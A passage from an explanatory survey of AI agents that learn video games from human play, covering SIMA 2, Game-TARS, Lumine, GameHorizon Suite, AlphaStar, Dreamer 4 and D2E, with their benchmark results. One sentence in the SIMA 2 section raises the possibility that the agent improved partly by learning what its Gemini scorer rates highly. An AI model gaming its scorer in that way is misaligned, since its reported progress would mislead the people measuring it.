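In one demonstration, a user tells SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato". It infers that this means the red house and walks there. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay annotations were in English. It learned how to walk to a house from the recordings, but its knowledge of tomatoes and other languages came from Gemini.

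### Familiar games and new ones

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players. It was weakest at combat and gathering resources. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for instance, requires creeping up from downwind and striking before it runs.

Human players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and often failed because they weren't ready or the connection lagged. They did better without the limits, so the timed comparison may understate human ability.

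The doubled success rate does not show how much Gemini contributed either, because SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning, written reasoning and an extra game to train on. The results show more clearly that what the Gemini models had learned from the web was not enough to play. Without training on play, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts.

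The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games absent from its gameplay training, ASKA (a Viking survival game first released in June 2024) and Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 managed only two of 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts in 26.

SIMA 2 had not been trained to play Minecraft, but the game was hardly new to Gemini, since the web is full of writing about it. ASKA is a better test of an unfamiliar game. People who had never played these games succeeded in about 32% of first attempts at a selection of ASKA tasks and 19% in Minecraft. The team says SIMA 2 is approaching that level, but warns against reading much into the comparison. People more often failed by running out of time, whereas the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

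In a third new game, The Gunk, the player cleans up slime with a suction device found in none of the training games. SIMA 2 read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game with a person giving it instructions.

Learning to play made the model somewhat worse at other things. The table gives the change in its scores relative to the original Gemini model:

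| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* calls this a minor regression, but losing a quarter of the mathematics score seems more than minor, even if some of it comes back. Still, SIMA 2 kept most of Gemini's abilities, whereas training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation.

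For harder tasks, the team gave Gemini Pro the recent video and had it send instructions to SIMA 2. Together, the two models built a campfire from a diagram. SIMA 2 has to be small to respond quickly, so Gemini Pro does the slower reasoning while SIMA 2 controls the game.

### Practice without new demonstrations

People cannot record demonstrations for every game, so the team also had SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without them. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably do. SIMA 2 tries it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos.

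SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. It had learned, for example, to put out a campfire and recognise a rain collector.

The same Gemini scores were used to train the agent and to measure its progress, so some of the improvement may come from learning to do what Gemini scores highly. A separate test in the game ASKA is more convincing. After practising on tasks that Gemini made up, the agent followed a person's instructions through the early stages and built a shelter within an hour, while the original SIMA 2 did not get nearly as far.

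The team repeated the exercise in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces playable environments from a description. SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the tasks it practised, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, which it had not practised. The tasks mostly involved finding something and walking to it. The method needs no new human play, but as in VPT, the agent first had to learn by imitation so that it would sometimes succeed.

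### Game-TARS and players who think aloud

Game-TARS trained on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games. Its developers give the size of the main training stage as 526 billion tokens, but much of this is not gameplay. In their breakdown by source, 233 billion tokens come from games, 200 billion from general text-and-image material such as captions and questions about pictures, and over 20 billion from agents doing research, coding and office tasks. (These items add up to less than the stated total.)

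For more than half of the gameplay tokens, players said what they were thinking at least three times a minute as they played. Speech recognition turned this into text and a language model tidied it up. The team preferred live commentary because it's hard to reconstruct a player's thoughts from a video.

Each input in the recordings was slightly late, so it could be paired with a frame that already showed its effect. A policy trained on such pairs would become an inverse dynamics model and play worse. The team corrected the timing by tracking the mouse pointer in the video and matching its movements to the log.

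Some players also stopped playing while they talked, which attached a lot of reasoning to null actions. To fix this, the team looked for steps where the model failed to predict the player's action without thinking first. It had the model write new thoughts for those steps and kept only those that led the model to the player's action. This checks that a thought helps predict the action, but the player may have had a different reason.

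Thinking at every step turned out to be a bad idea in some games:

| When the agent thinks | Minecraft success | Doom reward | Time to first checkpoint in a race | 2048 score | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| When needed | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

Planning helps with every move in 2048, a puzzle about sliding numbered tiles. In Doom, however, constant thinking slowed the agent down and sometimes led it to judge wrongly that it had already reached its goal, so it stopped.

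### Making the model notice when a key changes

More than 90% of the actions in Game-TARS's recordings repeat the previous one, which invites the copycat problem that spoiled early versions of Open-P2P's policy. VPT deleted null actions from its data, but players sometimes need to wait. Game-TARS keeps every step and gives repeats less weight in the training loss:

L = −Σ_t ω_t log P(a_t | H_t), with ω_t = γ^(k_t − 1)

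H_t is the history of frames and actions, k_t is the number of steps in a row the action has stayed the same, and γ is one half. If a player holds W for 20 steps, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to just under 2. The step where the player first presses the key therefore gets about half of the total weight, instead of the twentieth it would get if all steps were weighted equally.

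With this change, the model's accuracy on held-out recordings fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on actions that were not repeats rose from 12% to 39%. Its success rate in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. It also did better on tasks in menus, while its performance at exploration and handling objects hardly changed. Without the change, the model predicted players' actions better overall but played worse, because most of its correct predictions were that a player would keep holding down a key.

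The team also dealt with players' different settings, which had added noise to NitroGen's labels. It randomly reassigned keys in the training data and described the new controls in the prompt, so "move forward" might be X in one recording and W in another. The method requires a model that can read, because the model has to find the right key in the prompt instead of always pressing W to move forward.

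### What more games and more text added

On a set of over 800 Minecraft tasks, a small version of Game-TARS succeeded in 72% of those that involve exploring and handling objects, compared with 42% for the best earlier agents. It succeeded in 55% of menu tasks, compared with 37%, and in 66% of fights, compared with 32%. The training data included Minecraft, so these results measure performance on new tasks but not on a new game.

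The scaling experiments partly show where this skill comes from. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the Minecraft success rate from 42% to 65%. Adding general text-and-image data and recordings of other computer work then raised it to 72%. The gain from other games looks much larger than any in NitroGen's tests, but the team didn't try adding the same amount of Minecraft data instead, which might have helped even more.

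The last step, from 65% to 72%, does not measure the full value of text either, because every model in the comparison had learned from web text and images before training on gameplay. The same is true of Lumine's ablations, which vary the gameplay and the reasoning but always begin with a trained vision-language model. The evidence for what that model contributes is therefore mostly indirect.

Game-TARS also did well in games it had not trained on. In tests on four Doom maps, it beat GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general models that are now well over a year old, on almost all of them. In four simple browser games, its best score in five attempts was close to or above the best score among at least four people who were new to the games. The browser games paused while the model computed its next move, but the people did not need these pauses.

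### Lumine, trained on a single game

Lumine learned from far fewer recordings, all from Genshin Impact, a large open-world adventure game. Each paid player started a new account and took about 30 hours to work through the game's first region. The resulting 2,424 hours were used in three stages of training that started from Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that anyone can download.

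For the first stage, the team removed most idle moments and shaky camera movements, leaving 1,731 hours of frames and actions without instructions. The model could pick up objects and talk to characters after training on less than 100 hours of this data, and could fight and use menus fairly reliably after about 1,000. It needed nearly all the data to learn to find its way around. A smaller, 2-billion-parameter version began to play worse after 1,200 hours even though its training loss was still falling.

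Lumine's second training stage used 200 hours of play with instructions. The model by then tended to carry on with whatever it was doing, so the team looked for moments when players switched activities and had GPT-4.1 write an instruction for the few seconds around each switch. For the third stage, people wrote down a player's likely thoughts for 15 hours of play. Lumine learned from these to write a thought when the situation changes and otherwise to act without one.

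After the second stage, Lumine succeeded in over 80% of simple tasks in each of four categories. When trained without the first stage, it did worse overall, especially on hard tasks, but slightly better at talking to characters. The team attributes this exception to the recordings, in which players mostly walk past characters.

More detailed instructions could also make up for gaps in the agent's ability. When told only to collect an item floating in the air, the agent succeeded in one attempt out of five. It succeeded every time when the instruction was to climb the pillar on the right first and then take the item on the left. The agent could already climb and glide, so it had evidently lacked a plan for reaching the item.

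The third stage made a difference on long missions. The team divided the first act of the story into five parts and ran each three times. Lumine completed 14 of the 15 attempts with reasoning and 10 without. Without reasoning, it was easily distracted by puzzles and enemies along the way and forgot where it was going. It then moved on to missions it knew less well, or not at all:

| Mission | What Lumine had trained on | Lumine's time | People's average time |
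|---|---|---|---|
| Genshin Impact, Act I | Play and written thoughts | 56 minutes | 78 minutes (new players), 53 (experts) |
| Genshin Impact, Acts II and III | Play only | 4.7 hours | 3.6 hours (experts) |
| Wuthering Waves, first two missions | Nothing from this game | 107 minutes | 101 minutes (new players) |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter | Nothing from this game | 7 hours | 4.7 hours (new players) |

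These results are impressive for an agent trained on one game. Wuthering Waves came out after the cut-off date of Qwen2-VL's training data, so the data can't have covered it. But its controls and combat are similar to those of Genshin Impact, and these games use golden markers or other hints to show the player where to go. Lumine struggled more as the games became less alike. In Honkai: Star Rail, where characters can't jump, it kept trying to jump across gaps. In Black Myth: Wukong, which hides its health bars while the player explores, it mistook the game for a cutscene and waited for it to end, and it couldn't complete the longer tasks.

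Some of Lumine's habits come straight from the recordings. It rarely used fast travel and never healed its characters on purpose, and the 15 hours of written thoughts contained few or no examples of either. Those hours covered only the first hour of the game, before players have much need for fast travel or healing. Qwen2-VL may well have seen Genshin Impact guides that explain both, but any knowledge it gained from them did not turn into action by itself.

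Building an agent on a text-and-image model does not guarantee that it will interpret the screen correctly. Nearly half of Lumine's failures on short tasks came from misunderstanding what was on the screen, often because it overlooked a small object. Clumsy use of the controls accounted for the smallest share. Lumine also needs four Nvidia H20 data-centre processors to keep up with the game.

### Testing 47 models on the same games

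ByteDance and Google DeepMind tested their agents on different tasks, so the results are hard to compare. In September 2026, researchers led by Tencent, a Chinese games and technology company, tried to provide a common test with *GameHorizon Suite*. Its data consist of 5,000 hours of play by 100 experienced players in 21 games, with their key presses and mouse movements recorded.

A vision-language model wrote instructions for the recordings at three time scales. The shortest cover actions of one to five seconds, such as reloading a weapon. The next cover goals of one to two minutes, and the longest cover strategies of five to eight minutes, such as defending a bridge. The model started with the short clips and combined them into longer ones. Working from short to long was much easier for the four models tested, which picked the right goal for a series of small steps 98.4% of the time but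 the right steps for a goal only 69.5% of the time.

The researchers turned part of the data into questions with four possible answers. One task is to pick the correct sequence of actions, given some frames and a short instruction. The others are to pick the right way to break a goal into steps, and to pick the set of instructions and actions that fits a video.

The 44 models that can answer questions averaged 64.7% across the three tasks, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-6-Astra came first with 80.2%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 77.3%, and the weakest model scored 44.6%. Choosing the right actions was the hardest task, at 57.3% on average.

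The other three models, all dedicated game agents, were tested only on the action task. Open-P2P's policy scored 24.4%, NitroGen 22.0% and JARVIS-VLA, a Minecraft agent built on a vision-language model, 28.1%. On Minecraft recordings from VPT, which it had trained on, JARVIS-VLA scored 54.2%, while Gemma 4 31B, a general model without that training, scored 54.1%.

The dedicated agents may play better than chance, because this test scored them only indirectly. They can't choose an answer, so a program compared the keys they pressed with each of the four options and took the closest match. Doing nothing counted as a wrong answer. NitroGen also can't read the instruction, and the program had to translate its gamepad actions into keys. In live games, NitroGen completed about half of its tasks.

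### Recognising an action and planning one

The researchers gave four of the models, two Qwen and two Gemini, extra sets of 200 questions to find out what makes the action task difficult. Some asked what the player was doing in the frames, and others what the player should do next:

| What the model received | Current action | Future action |
|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 44.5% | 34.6% |
| Frames and short instruction | 58.6% | 34.8% |
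| Frames and instructions at all three scales | 60.0% | 41.8% |

Accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher for current actions than for future ones with frames alone, and 18 points higher with all the instructions. VPT's inverse dynamics model had a similar advantage over its policy. The questions about future actions may also be a little unfair, since a sensible action counts as wrong if the player did something else.

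The longer instructions account for the reported gain of 7.2 points in planning, from 34.6% to 41.8%. The models received these instructions only as part of the question, so the gain doesn't show that training on the dataset makes an agent better. Almost all of the gain also comes from the two Gemini models, which improved by 12.5 and 13.5 points. One Qwen model improved by 2.5 points, and the other didn't improve.

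Another reason for caution is that the model that wrote the longer instructions had access to the whole clip, including what the player did later. An instruction such as "defend the bridge" may therefore give away part of the answer. A person giving orders would also reveal the goal, so the instructions are realistic in that sense, but the gain reflects the agent being told the goal more than its ability to plan without one.

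### From multiple choice to live play

To check whether the questions measure anything useful, the researchers had 12 of the general models play Minecraft. They set 20 longer tasks made up of 62 steps, such as getting milk, baking a cake and placing it on a table. If a model failed a step, the game moved to the point the model should have reached, so that it could attempt the next step.

The models ranked in the same order by completed steps as by multiple-choice score. This strongly supports using the questions to compare general models, although the researchers had picked three models from each quarter of the table, which makes a clear order more likely. No dedicated game agent was tested, so the result doesn't justify ranking NitroGen or Open-P2P by their answers.

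The scores are much less informative about how well a model can play. InternVL3.5-8B answered 55.8% of the questions correctly but completed only two of the 62 steps. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 70.7% and completed two of the 20 full tasks. A model answering a question picks the correct action from four choices, whereas a model playing the game has to come up with the action, carry it out accurately and continue from the result. Gemini 3.6 Flash often identified what it was supposed to do but put objects in the wrong place.

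GPT-6-Astra completed 41 of the 62 steps and nine of the 20 tasks. Less than a year earlier, the SIMA Team had concluded from Gemini's single-digit scores that models do not learn to act in such worlds from text and images alone. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, and GPT-6-Astra may also have trained on gameplay. But a general model can now do a fair amount in Minecraft without a separate imitation stage, so recordings have to add more than they did in 2025 to be worth collecting.

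## Reinforcement learning on top of human play: AlphaStar and Dreamer 4

Behaviour cloning doesn't train an agent to play better than the people it copied. Training with a reward can, and this is how VPT's agent learned to find diamonds. To measure how much the reward adds, researchers must compare agents that learned from the same recordings with and without it. They have done this in detail for AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II from human replays and then played against other versions of itself, and for Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from recordings and then practised inside a world model.

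### Copying StarCraft II players

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy their opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to play it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). The agent is old now, but tests of it still show clearly what the human recordings contributed.

StarCraft II replays contain the players' exact commands, so AlphaStar's team didn't have to infer any actions. AlphaStar received a list of the visible units and their attributes instead of an image, and at each step it chose from about 10^26 possible actions.

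The team first trained AlphaStar to imitate human play, using 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They then fine-tuned the agent on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, which raised its win rate against the game's "elite" bot from 87% to 96% in one match-up. In anonymous online games against people, this imitation agent reached an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players.

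That is a strong result for imitation alone, but it is about 2,500 points below the players whose games the agent was trained on last. Compounding error probably explains part of the gap. Most of the training games also came from weaker players.

### A league of opponents

The agents then played each other, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An agent that only plays its latest self can go round in circles, because strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a "league" of opponents. In many of its games, agent A met opponent B with a probability proportional to

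(1 − P[A beats B])^p

If p is 2, and A beats one opponent 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, A plays the second 25 times as often as the first. The league also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's ratings with the game's three races were 5,835, 6,048 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players. Their average was about 2,350 points higher than the agent's rating after imitation alone. According to the game's rating formula, the imitation-only agent would win fewer than one in 10,000 games against the final one.

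### What the replays contributed to exploration

To find out what the human data did, the team trained agents that used it in different ways. These tests covered one map and one race, with 10 billion training steps for reinforcement learning:

| How the agent learned | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
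| The same, with a penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as extra goals | 1,540 |

A bot that does nothing has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's "very easy" bot has 418. The agent trained without human data was worse than the "very easy" bot, the weakest in the comparison that actually plays, though longer training might have helped.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why exploration is hard. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. Flying units might be better, but to discover this, the agent would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps. Any half-finished attempt makes it lose more often, so reinforcement learning trains it to avoid flying units.

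Starting from the imitating policy was not enough to solve this problem. It gained only 84 Elo points over imitation, which implies about 62 wins in 100 games. Adding a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the human policy throughout training, as VPT later did, gained another 380 points.

The extra goals came from individual human games. The program sampled a player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units) and sometimes rewarded the agent for following it. This made the agent practise strategies that it might otherwise have dropped before it became good at them. With all these uses of human data, the agent would beat the one trained only by imitation in about 97 games out of 100.

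### Rewards without new games

AlphaStar's league needed an enormous number of new matches. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, tested how far a reward could take an agent without any. They used offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded actions and their outcomes, with a fixed set of 1.4 million human games (over 30 years of play). These results are also history, but the comparison is unusually direct:

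| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,380 |
| Behaviour cloning, fine-tuned on top players' games | 1,485 |
| Best agent with offline reinforcement learning | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar after league training | 2,968 |

The scale differs from the one in the previous table. The last row is also not directly comparable, because AlphaStar used a separate network for each race and several orders of magnitude more computing power. Even so, the best offline agent gained only 93 points over fine-tuned cloning, partly by searching ahead while it played.

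Many other offline methods did worse than cloning, and one never beat the built-in bot. An agent can easily overvalue an action that no player tried, and a fixed set of recordings contains no game that would correct the mistake. When Mathieu and colleagues used search during training as well, the policy soon collapsed to a few overvalued actions.

Cloning from a tenth of the games gave almost the same win rate against the built-in bot as cloning from all of them, so more replays of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

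### How Dreamer 4 builds a practice game

An agent can use a world model to try actions that are missing from the recordings. Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent from 2025, trains its world model on 2,541 hours of VPT's contractor recordings, which include the players' exact inputs.

First, a network compresses each video frame into 256 tokens. It learns to do this by reconstructing frames with random patches hidden.

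A second network, the world model itself, predicts the tokens of the next frame from up to 9.6 seconds of earlier frames and the accompanying key presses and mouse movements. Like MIRA, it learns by removing noise from corrupted frames. It generates 21 frames a second on one Nvidia H100 processor, slightly faster than Minecraft's normal speed.

The team then added a policy and a reward model to this network. Both receive one of 20 tasks as input, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from stretches of play in which someone completed one of these tasks. The reward model learns to predict success from the game events stored with the recordings.

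The team took two steps to keep the world model's predictions from being too optimistic. It hid the task from the part that predicts the frames, which might otherwise learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, whatever the agent does. The team also trained that part only on ordinary stretches of play, because training on a selection of successes would make it predict success too often.

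The last step is reinforcement learning in imagined play. The program takes a moment from the recordings and lets the policy continue from there. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the reward model scores it. A further part of the network estimates how much reward is still to come. If a stretch of play turns out better than that estimate, the policy makes its actions more likely, and if it turns out worse, less likely. In simplified form, training minimises

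L = ½ · mean(log π on worse steps) − ½ · mean(log π on better steps) + 0.3 · KL(π, π_clone)

In Dreamer 4, an imagined result counts as better whether it exceeds the estimate by a little or a lot. If the estimate was 0.4, results of 0.41 and 0.7 are treated the same. A KL term keeps the policy close to the cloned one, as in AlphaStar and VPT.

Rewards also shrink by 0.3% for every step of delay. A reward one minute (1,200 steps) away counts for less than 3% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. Dividing the path to the diamond into short tasks, each with its own reward, avoids this problem.

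### From logs to diamonds

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* compares Dreamer 4 with agents that learned only by imitation. Each played 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, starting with nothing. These are the percentages of episodes in which they obtained each item:

| Agent | Log | Crafting table | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
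| VPT, fine-tuned on early play | 84.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch | 97.3 | 93.5 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 99.6 | 99.1 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows show the effect of the reward, since they differ only in the imagined practice. This practice made no difference for easy items but raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful runs from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The agent is the first to obtain diamonds after training without playing the game, but it did so in only seven episodes (0.7%).

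A larger improvement came from the world model, before any reinforcement learning. Agents cloned from scratch obtained an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of attempts, compared with 16.9% for agents cloned on top of the world model. Both used the same recordings, so learning to predict the video evidently taught the network something useful for acting. The world model was also a better starting point than Gemma 3, a vision-language model trained on far more data.

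People also supplied the agent's plan for the test, a fixed list of 25 steps that ran from mining ten logs to looking for diamonds. The policy cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with task inputs but only 0.1% without them, so knowing the current task mattered more than the imagined practice did.

VPT's policy had no such instructions, so it is fairer to compare it with a clone that also had none. That clone, trained from scratch on the contractors' exact inputs, made a crafting table in 63.8% of episodes, compared with 4.7% for VPT. Dreamer 4's developers say it beat VPT's imitating policy with 100 times less data, but that figure is based on all 270,000 hours of web video that OpenAI found. VPT's policy trained on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is about 28.

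Practice in the real game still works much better where it is possible. VPT's final agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes. Dreamer 3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings, from 1,400 hours of its own play, although it had simplified crafting commands and could read its inventory as data.

### A hundred hours of labels

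The diamond agent had action labels for all of its video. In a separate experiment, the team trained world models on all 2,541 hours but gave them the players' inputs for only part of that time. It then tested how well each model predicted the next 16 frames of new recordings when given the true actions. In the table, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without any actions and 100% that of a model trained with all of them:

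| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

With inputs for 4% of the video, the world model learned most of what it could learn from the full set of labels. This matters when labelled video is scarce. Much of what a world model has to learn is visible without the inputs. Anyone who watches enough Minecraft sees that a block cracks before it breaks, and that the view can swing left or right. Unlabelled video doesn't show which of these things the player is about to cause. From a small labelled part, the model can learn that the left mouse button makes the block crack, and then apply this to everything it has watched.

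The learned connection between actions and video also carried over to scenery without action labels. The team gave a model action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, while the Nether and the End appeared only in unlabelled video. In those two places, the model still achieved 76% of the benefit of full action labelling in pixel accuracy and 80% in structural similarity.

VPT's inverse dynamics model also needed only about 100 labelled hours. VPT used it to pseudo-label every frame of web video, whereas a world model can learn from unlabelled frames directly. But the Dreamer 4 experiment measured predictions less than a second ahead, and the team did not train an agent using the world model that had only 100 labelled hours. The unlabelled footage was also clean and came from the same contractors, so web video with logos, faces and other versions of the game would be a harder test.

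Other researchers have tested whether such savings also apply to control. In *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025), a model infers a code for the change between two frames, then learns from a few labelled examples which inputs match which code. On simulated control tasks, agents trained this way did well with about a tenth of the labelled samples that ordinary world models needed. *OneLA* (2026) applies a similar method to driving, robot and other video, and only about 13% of its training clips have real controls.

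Gameplay is a relatively easy case for this method because everyone in a game uses the same body and controls. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) points out that ordinary videos don't share a common body, which makes it harder to transfer the inferred actions to an agent.

### Where the imagined game goes wrong

To test the world model itself, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's world model retains only 9.6 seconds of play, so a house the player leaves behind may look different later. Items in the inventory are sometimes blurred or turn into other items, which is a serious flaw in a game about crafting.

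An agent that practises in a flawed world model can learn things that only work there. The risk grows as the agent improves, because it reaches situations that are rare in the human recordings. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy visits. It describes a system that feeds the new policy's real attempts back into the world model. This approach is much like DAgger, and it gives up the advantage of never needing the real environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* also names small amounts of such corrective data as a future direction.

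Rewards are another bottleneck, because imagined practice needs reward labels even though it reduces the need for action labels. The team could derive tasks and rewards from the events listed in Minecraft's recordings, such as "mined a log". Web video has no such list, so someone would have to label successes or trust another model to recognise them.

### Practice games made for the purpose

Later work has looked for cheaper places to practise than a commercial game. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, wrote 16 small games that exercise common skills such as aiming, driving and jumping. Because the team wrote the code, a program can read the score directly. The researchers first fine-tuned two vision-language models on only 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games, then trained them with reinforcement learning in the small games. They tested the models on 300 Minecraft tasks:

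| Stage of training | 9-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on play | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| After imitation | 10.5% | 23.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38.3% | 41.0% |

Minecraft wasn't one of the practice games, so some of the skill carried over. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain came from combat, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%, while in harvesting it rose only from 6.6% to 10.4%. Five of the 16 games were about fighting and two about aiming, but none required gathering materials in an open world. The experiment also used too few hours of recordings to test whether much more human play would have produced the same gain.

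In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had their agent practise in Minecraft itself. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised its success on short tasks from 65.1% to 80.7%, but success on long tasks, which combine many short ones, stayed at 14.3%. The agent lacked a way to keep track of progress and check whether each step was finished. When a planning model did this in a separate comparison, with the same trained policy, success on long tasks rose from 10.7% to 25.0%. Dreamer 4 had handled part of this with a hand-written list of 25 steps.

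A reward doesn't always help, even with short tasks. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, started from policies that succeeded 32% of the time after 1,000 demonstrations and 60% after 10,000. Training them further on their own attempts, with successes and failures marked, did not improve them beyond measurement noise. Reinforcement learning with a small network that adjusted the cloned policy's movements also failed to raise the success rate in any of four runs.

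## From games to robots: D2E and other transfer tests

Almost all agents trained on gameplay have only acted in games. *D2E* ("Desktop to Embodied AI"; Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same training also prepares a model to control a robot. The researchers recorded people playing games, trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on the recordings, and used it to label more gameplay from YouTube. The researchers then trained a vision-language model on the gameplay and fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations.

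### A labeller for many games

Fourteen people, some of them volunteers, recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. The games range from Grand Theft Auto V to the farming game Stardew Valley. The team trained and tested its models on 259 hours from 20 of the games, and kept two other games to test the IDM on material outside its training data.

The IDM started as InternVL3-1B, a vision-language model with about a billion parameters, and training it cost about $800 in computing. It records inputs as events instead of as one action per time step. If a player releases the space bar two seconds into a clip, the recording gets one entry with the key, the word "release" and the time. When the player does nothing, the model records nothing, so null actions don't fill the data as they did in VPT.

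A model of this kind reads a sequence from start to finish, so it normally has no access to later frames. To get round this, the team shifted the actions relative to the frames. When the IDM predicts the action at time t, it has already received the frames up to t + τ:

p(a_t | o_1, …, o_{t+τ}, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

If τ is zero, the latest frame still shows the view from before the player's input took effect. The model then has to guess what the player wants to do, just as a policy does. Choi and colleagues tried five values of τ on six of the training games:

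| Look-ahead | Mouse correlation, sideways | Mouse correlation, up and down | Keyboard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.11 | 0.05 | 38.6% |
| 50 ms | 0.80 | 0.73 | 49.2% |
| 100 ms | 0.80 | 0.78 | 73.0% |
| 150 ms | 0.89 | 0.82 | 76.7% |
| 200 ms | 0.89 | 0.84 | 74.0% |

A look-ahead of 50 milliseconds, or one frame, was enough to recover most of the mouse movement, but keyboard input required about 100 milliseconds. This is probably because moving the mouse shifts the whole picture at once, whereas a character who starts walking has barely moved one frame later. The team chose 100 milliseconds, although 150 gave better averages on every measure.

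The keyboard scores look low partly because the measure is strict. It divides time into 50-millisecond slots and counts only those in which a key goes down or up, either in the recording or in the prediction. If the player presses W at 1.04 seconds and the IDM predicts the press at 1.06, both slots count as wrong. NitroGen's measure, by comparison, also counted every correct prediction that a button was unpressed.

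### How well it labels unseen games

The two games kept for testing were Battlefield 6, a shooter, and Ogu and the Secret Forest, a 2D adventure. The team had only 2.3 hours of recordings from each. The table shows the keyboard accuracy of the general IDM and of a specialist trained on the game itself:

| Model | Battlefield 6 | Ogu and the Secret Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 62.4% | 11.7% |
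| General IDM, no data from the game | 47.8% | 27.8% |
| General IDM, given a short stretch of true inputs | 52.6% | 28.0% |
| General IDM, fine-tuned on the game | 58.6% | 26.9% |

*D2E* reports in its text that the general model reached 63% accuracy on Battlefield 6, matching or slightly beating the specialist, but in the paper's table the general model is about 15 points behind. The 63% may come from a different column, since the correlation for vertical mouse movement was 0.63. In the 2D game, the general model did more than twice as well as the specialist but still got nearly three quarters of the key events wrong.

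The general model's estimates of how far the mouse moved in Battlefield 6 were also off by a factor of more than three, because the model had no data on the player's mouse sensitivity. A short stretch of true inputs reduced the error to about 6%, but this correction isn't possible for web video.

The team searched YouTube for each game's name plus "no commentary" and labelled 1,055 hours of video. It says it used videos with permissive licences, though it also describes getting round YouTube's bot detection. The IDM had already trained on all 20 games in these videos, so the robot experiments don't test the most attractive use of a general IDM, which is labelling games it hasn't trained on.

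### Simulated arms

The team compared three versions of InternVL3-1B. The first had no gameplay training, the second trained on the 259 hours of human recordings, and the third trained on the pseudo-labeled YouTube videos and then on the human recordings. All three then trained on the same robot demonstrations.

LIBERO is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects. It has four sets of ten tasks. In three of them, the layout, the objects or the goal varies, and the fourth consists of longer tasks with several steps. These are the success rates, with 500 attempts per set:

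| Training on gameplay | Layout | Objects | Goal | Long tasks | Average |
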